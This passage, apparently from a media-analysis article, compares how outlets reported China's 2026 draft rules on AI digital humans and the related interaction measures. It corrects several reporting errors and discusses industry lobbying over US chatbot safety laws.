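Industry money may explain part of this, but it isn't the only obstacle. The House and Senate disagree about the duty of care, and civil liberties groups oppose several of the bills on principle. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues against another federal proposal on similar grounds. The evidence of industry influence is stronger in the states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026),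 an NPR investigation, found technology companies trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their main products would be exempt, which would leave them no need to block the laws.

### What other reporters emphasised

Wilkins credits Reuters with the first English report on the draft. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) leads with the rules on labels and children, as he does. But it also reports the bans on inciting subversion and undermining national unity, which Wilkins omits, and it connects the draft with Beijing's efforts to keep control as AI advances and to align the industry with "socialist values".

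That is his most serious omission, because he presents the draft as an example of what a national government can do. Readers can't judge whether "Chinese-style" regulation is refreshing without knowing that the draft would also forbid an avatar to contradict the Communist Party's history.

The Pakistani newspaper Express Tribune illustrated the Reuters report with a photograph of a humanoid robot in Dalian, although the draft doesn't cover robots.

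AFP, the French news agency, focused more on the people who make and use digital humans. Its report, which The Star carried, begins with Zhang Xinyu and the avatar of her dead father. It puts the size of the Chinese industry at about 4.1 billion yuan ($600 million) in 2024, up 85 percent in a year. The founder of the company that made the avatar welcomes regulation as good for the industry. AFP also reports the fines and quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, saying that one of China's goals in regulating technology is to protect its "sovereignty and political objectives". Of the English news reports compared here, AFP's gives the best sense of why a government might want both more digital humans and more control over them.

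Chinese state media emphasised protection and growth. In China Daily, Li reported that the CAC was aiming for "healthy and standardized development" and wrote that digital humans had given new momentum to public services, entertainment and marketing. CGTN said the goal was not to stop the progress of AI. It mentioned the ban on content that harms national security in a single sentence, alongside fraud and false promotion.

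CGTN also mentions a good rule that Wilkins missed. If a government office or court uses a digital human, the provider must have a person oversee it, and citizens must be able to refuse to deal with it. This rule, which is unrelated to romance or addiction, would help someone whose benefit claim an avatar keeps misunderstanding.

Some smaller outlets mixed up China's two sets of rules. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Proposes Rules for AI Digital Humans* gives the draft's comment deadline and its "digital human" label, but describes the text as covering "human-like interactive artificial intelligence services", which is the subject of the interaction measures. The newsletter Think Intelligence's *China Draws the Line on AI Companions With Sweeping 'Digital Human' Regulations* makes a worse mistake by saying the digital-human rules would require a human operator to take over when a user talks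 of suicide. That duty comes from the December 2025 draft of the interaction measures, and the CAC removed it from the final text, so neither set of rules now contains it.

Wilkins avoided this mistake about the rules, but he made a related one by contrasting an avatar law with deaths that involved chatbots. *As US bulldozes laws to make way for AI takeover*, on the video game site Attack of the Fanboy, also contrasts the two countries and adds that "maybe we could learn a thing or two" from China.

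### The same comparison in China

Chinese commentators had also pointed to deaths abroad. Two days after the CAC published the draft, Voice of China broadcast remarks by the child-protection lawyer Tong Lihua about suicides of minors in other countries. Tong didn't name a country, but CGTN cited the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III in the United States. CGTN's examples of digital impersonation are also American, including fake videos of Tom Cruise and an influencer accused of putting her own face on another woman's body.

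CGTN wrongly reports that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of self-harming behaviour. OpenAI gave that figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its estimate for possible suicidal planning was 0.15 percent. That would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users CGTN cites, more than twice as many as CGTN's percentage implies.

American cases are useful to Chinese state media because they show the danger without embarrassing a Chinese company or regulator. They are also well documented, since American families can sue and the complaints become public. The cases are still relevant to China, where teenagers use similar products, but they could lead Chinese readers to think that AI harms children mainly in America. Futurism's readers could also get the mistaken impression that only China protects children from AI.

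The draft's more immediate targets were in China, which had its own reasons to regulate digital humans. AFP notes that the CAC had already acted against AI-made copies of public figures in shopping livestreams, which it said had "severely damaged" the online environment. A hashtag about the elderly woman's video call with an avatar of her dead son drew more than 90 million views on the social network Weibo, and some people responded by calling for stricter rules against scammers.

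### Is "crackdown" the right word?

The draft encourages the industry as well as restricting it. According to Chen, it supports research, cooperation between companies and universities, and model projects in government and public services. He adds that the industry ministry's three-year plan for the "metaverse" backs research on digital humans, and that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have their own policies promoting them. In 2022, Beijing's city government set a target of 50 billion yuan for its digital human industry by 2025. That is about twelve times AFP's 2024 figure for the whole country, so either the city counted far more businesses or it fell far short of the target.

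The interaction measures take a similar approach. They encourage Chinese companies to develop their own algorithms and chips, and support "sandboxes", in which companies can test new services under supervision. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Xinhua that the measures would push companies to compete by making healthy products instead of by holding users' attention for longer. His prediction is optimistic, since companies would have to give up revenue, but it shows that supporters see the rules as a way to improve the industry rather than shrink it.

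"Crackdown" much better describes the CAC's 2026 enforcement campaigns, which relied on existing rules. The draft would mostly set out how companies may keep selling digital humans.

Beijing's treatment of Yuri, the AI-powered idol with more than a million followers, is one example of this. The Beijing Municipal Government reports that the development zone which gave her a "Digital Artist Card" in June 2026 also set up a panel to review applicants to its trial scheme. The panel checks who owns the rights to the character, whether the AI model's content is safe, and whether shows can run securely online and on stage. Yuri can earn money from her shows with the authorities' approval, but officials monitor digital humans in real time during commercial performances so that a person can step in quickly if something goes wrong.
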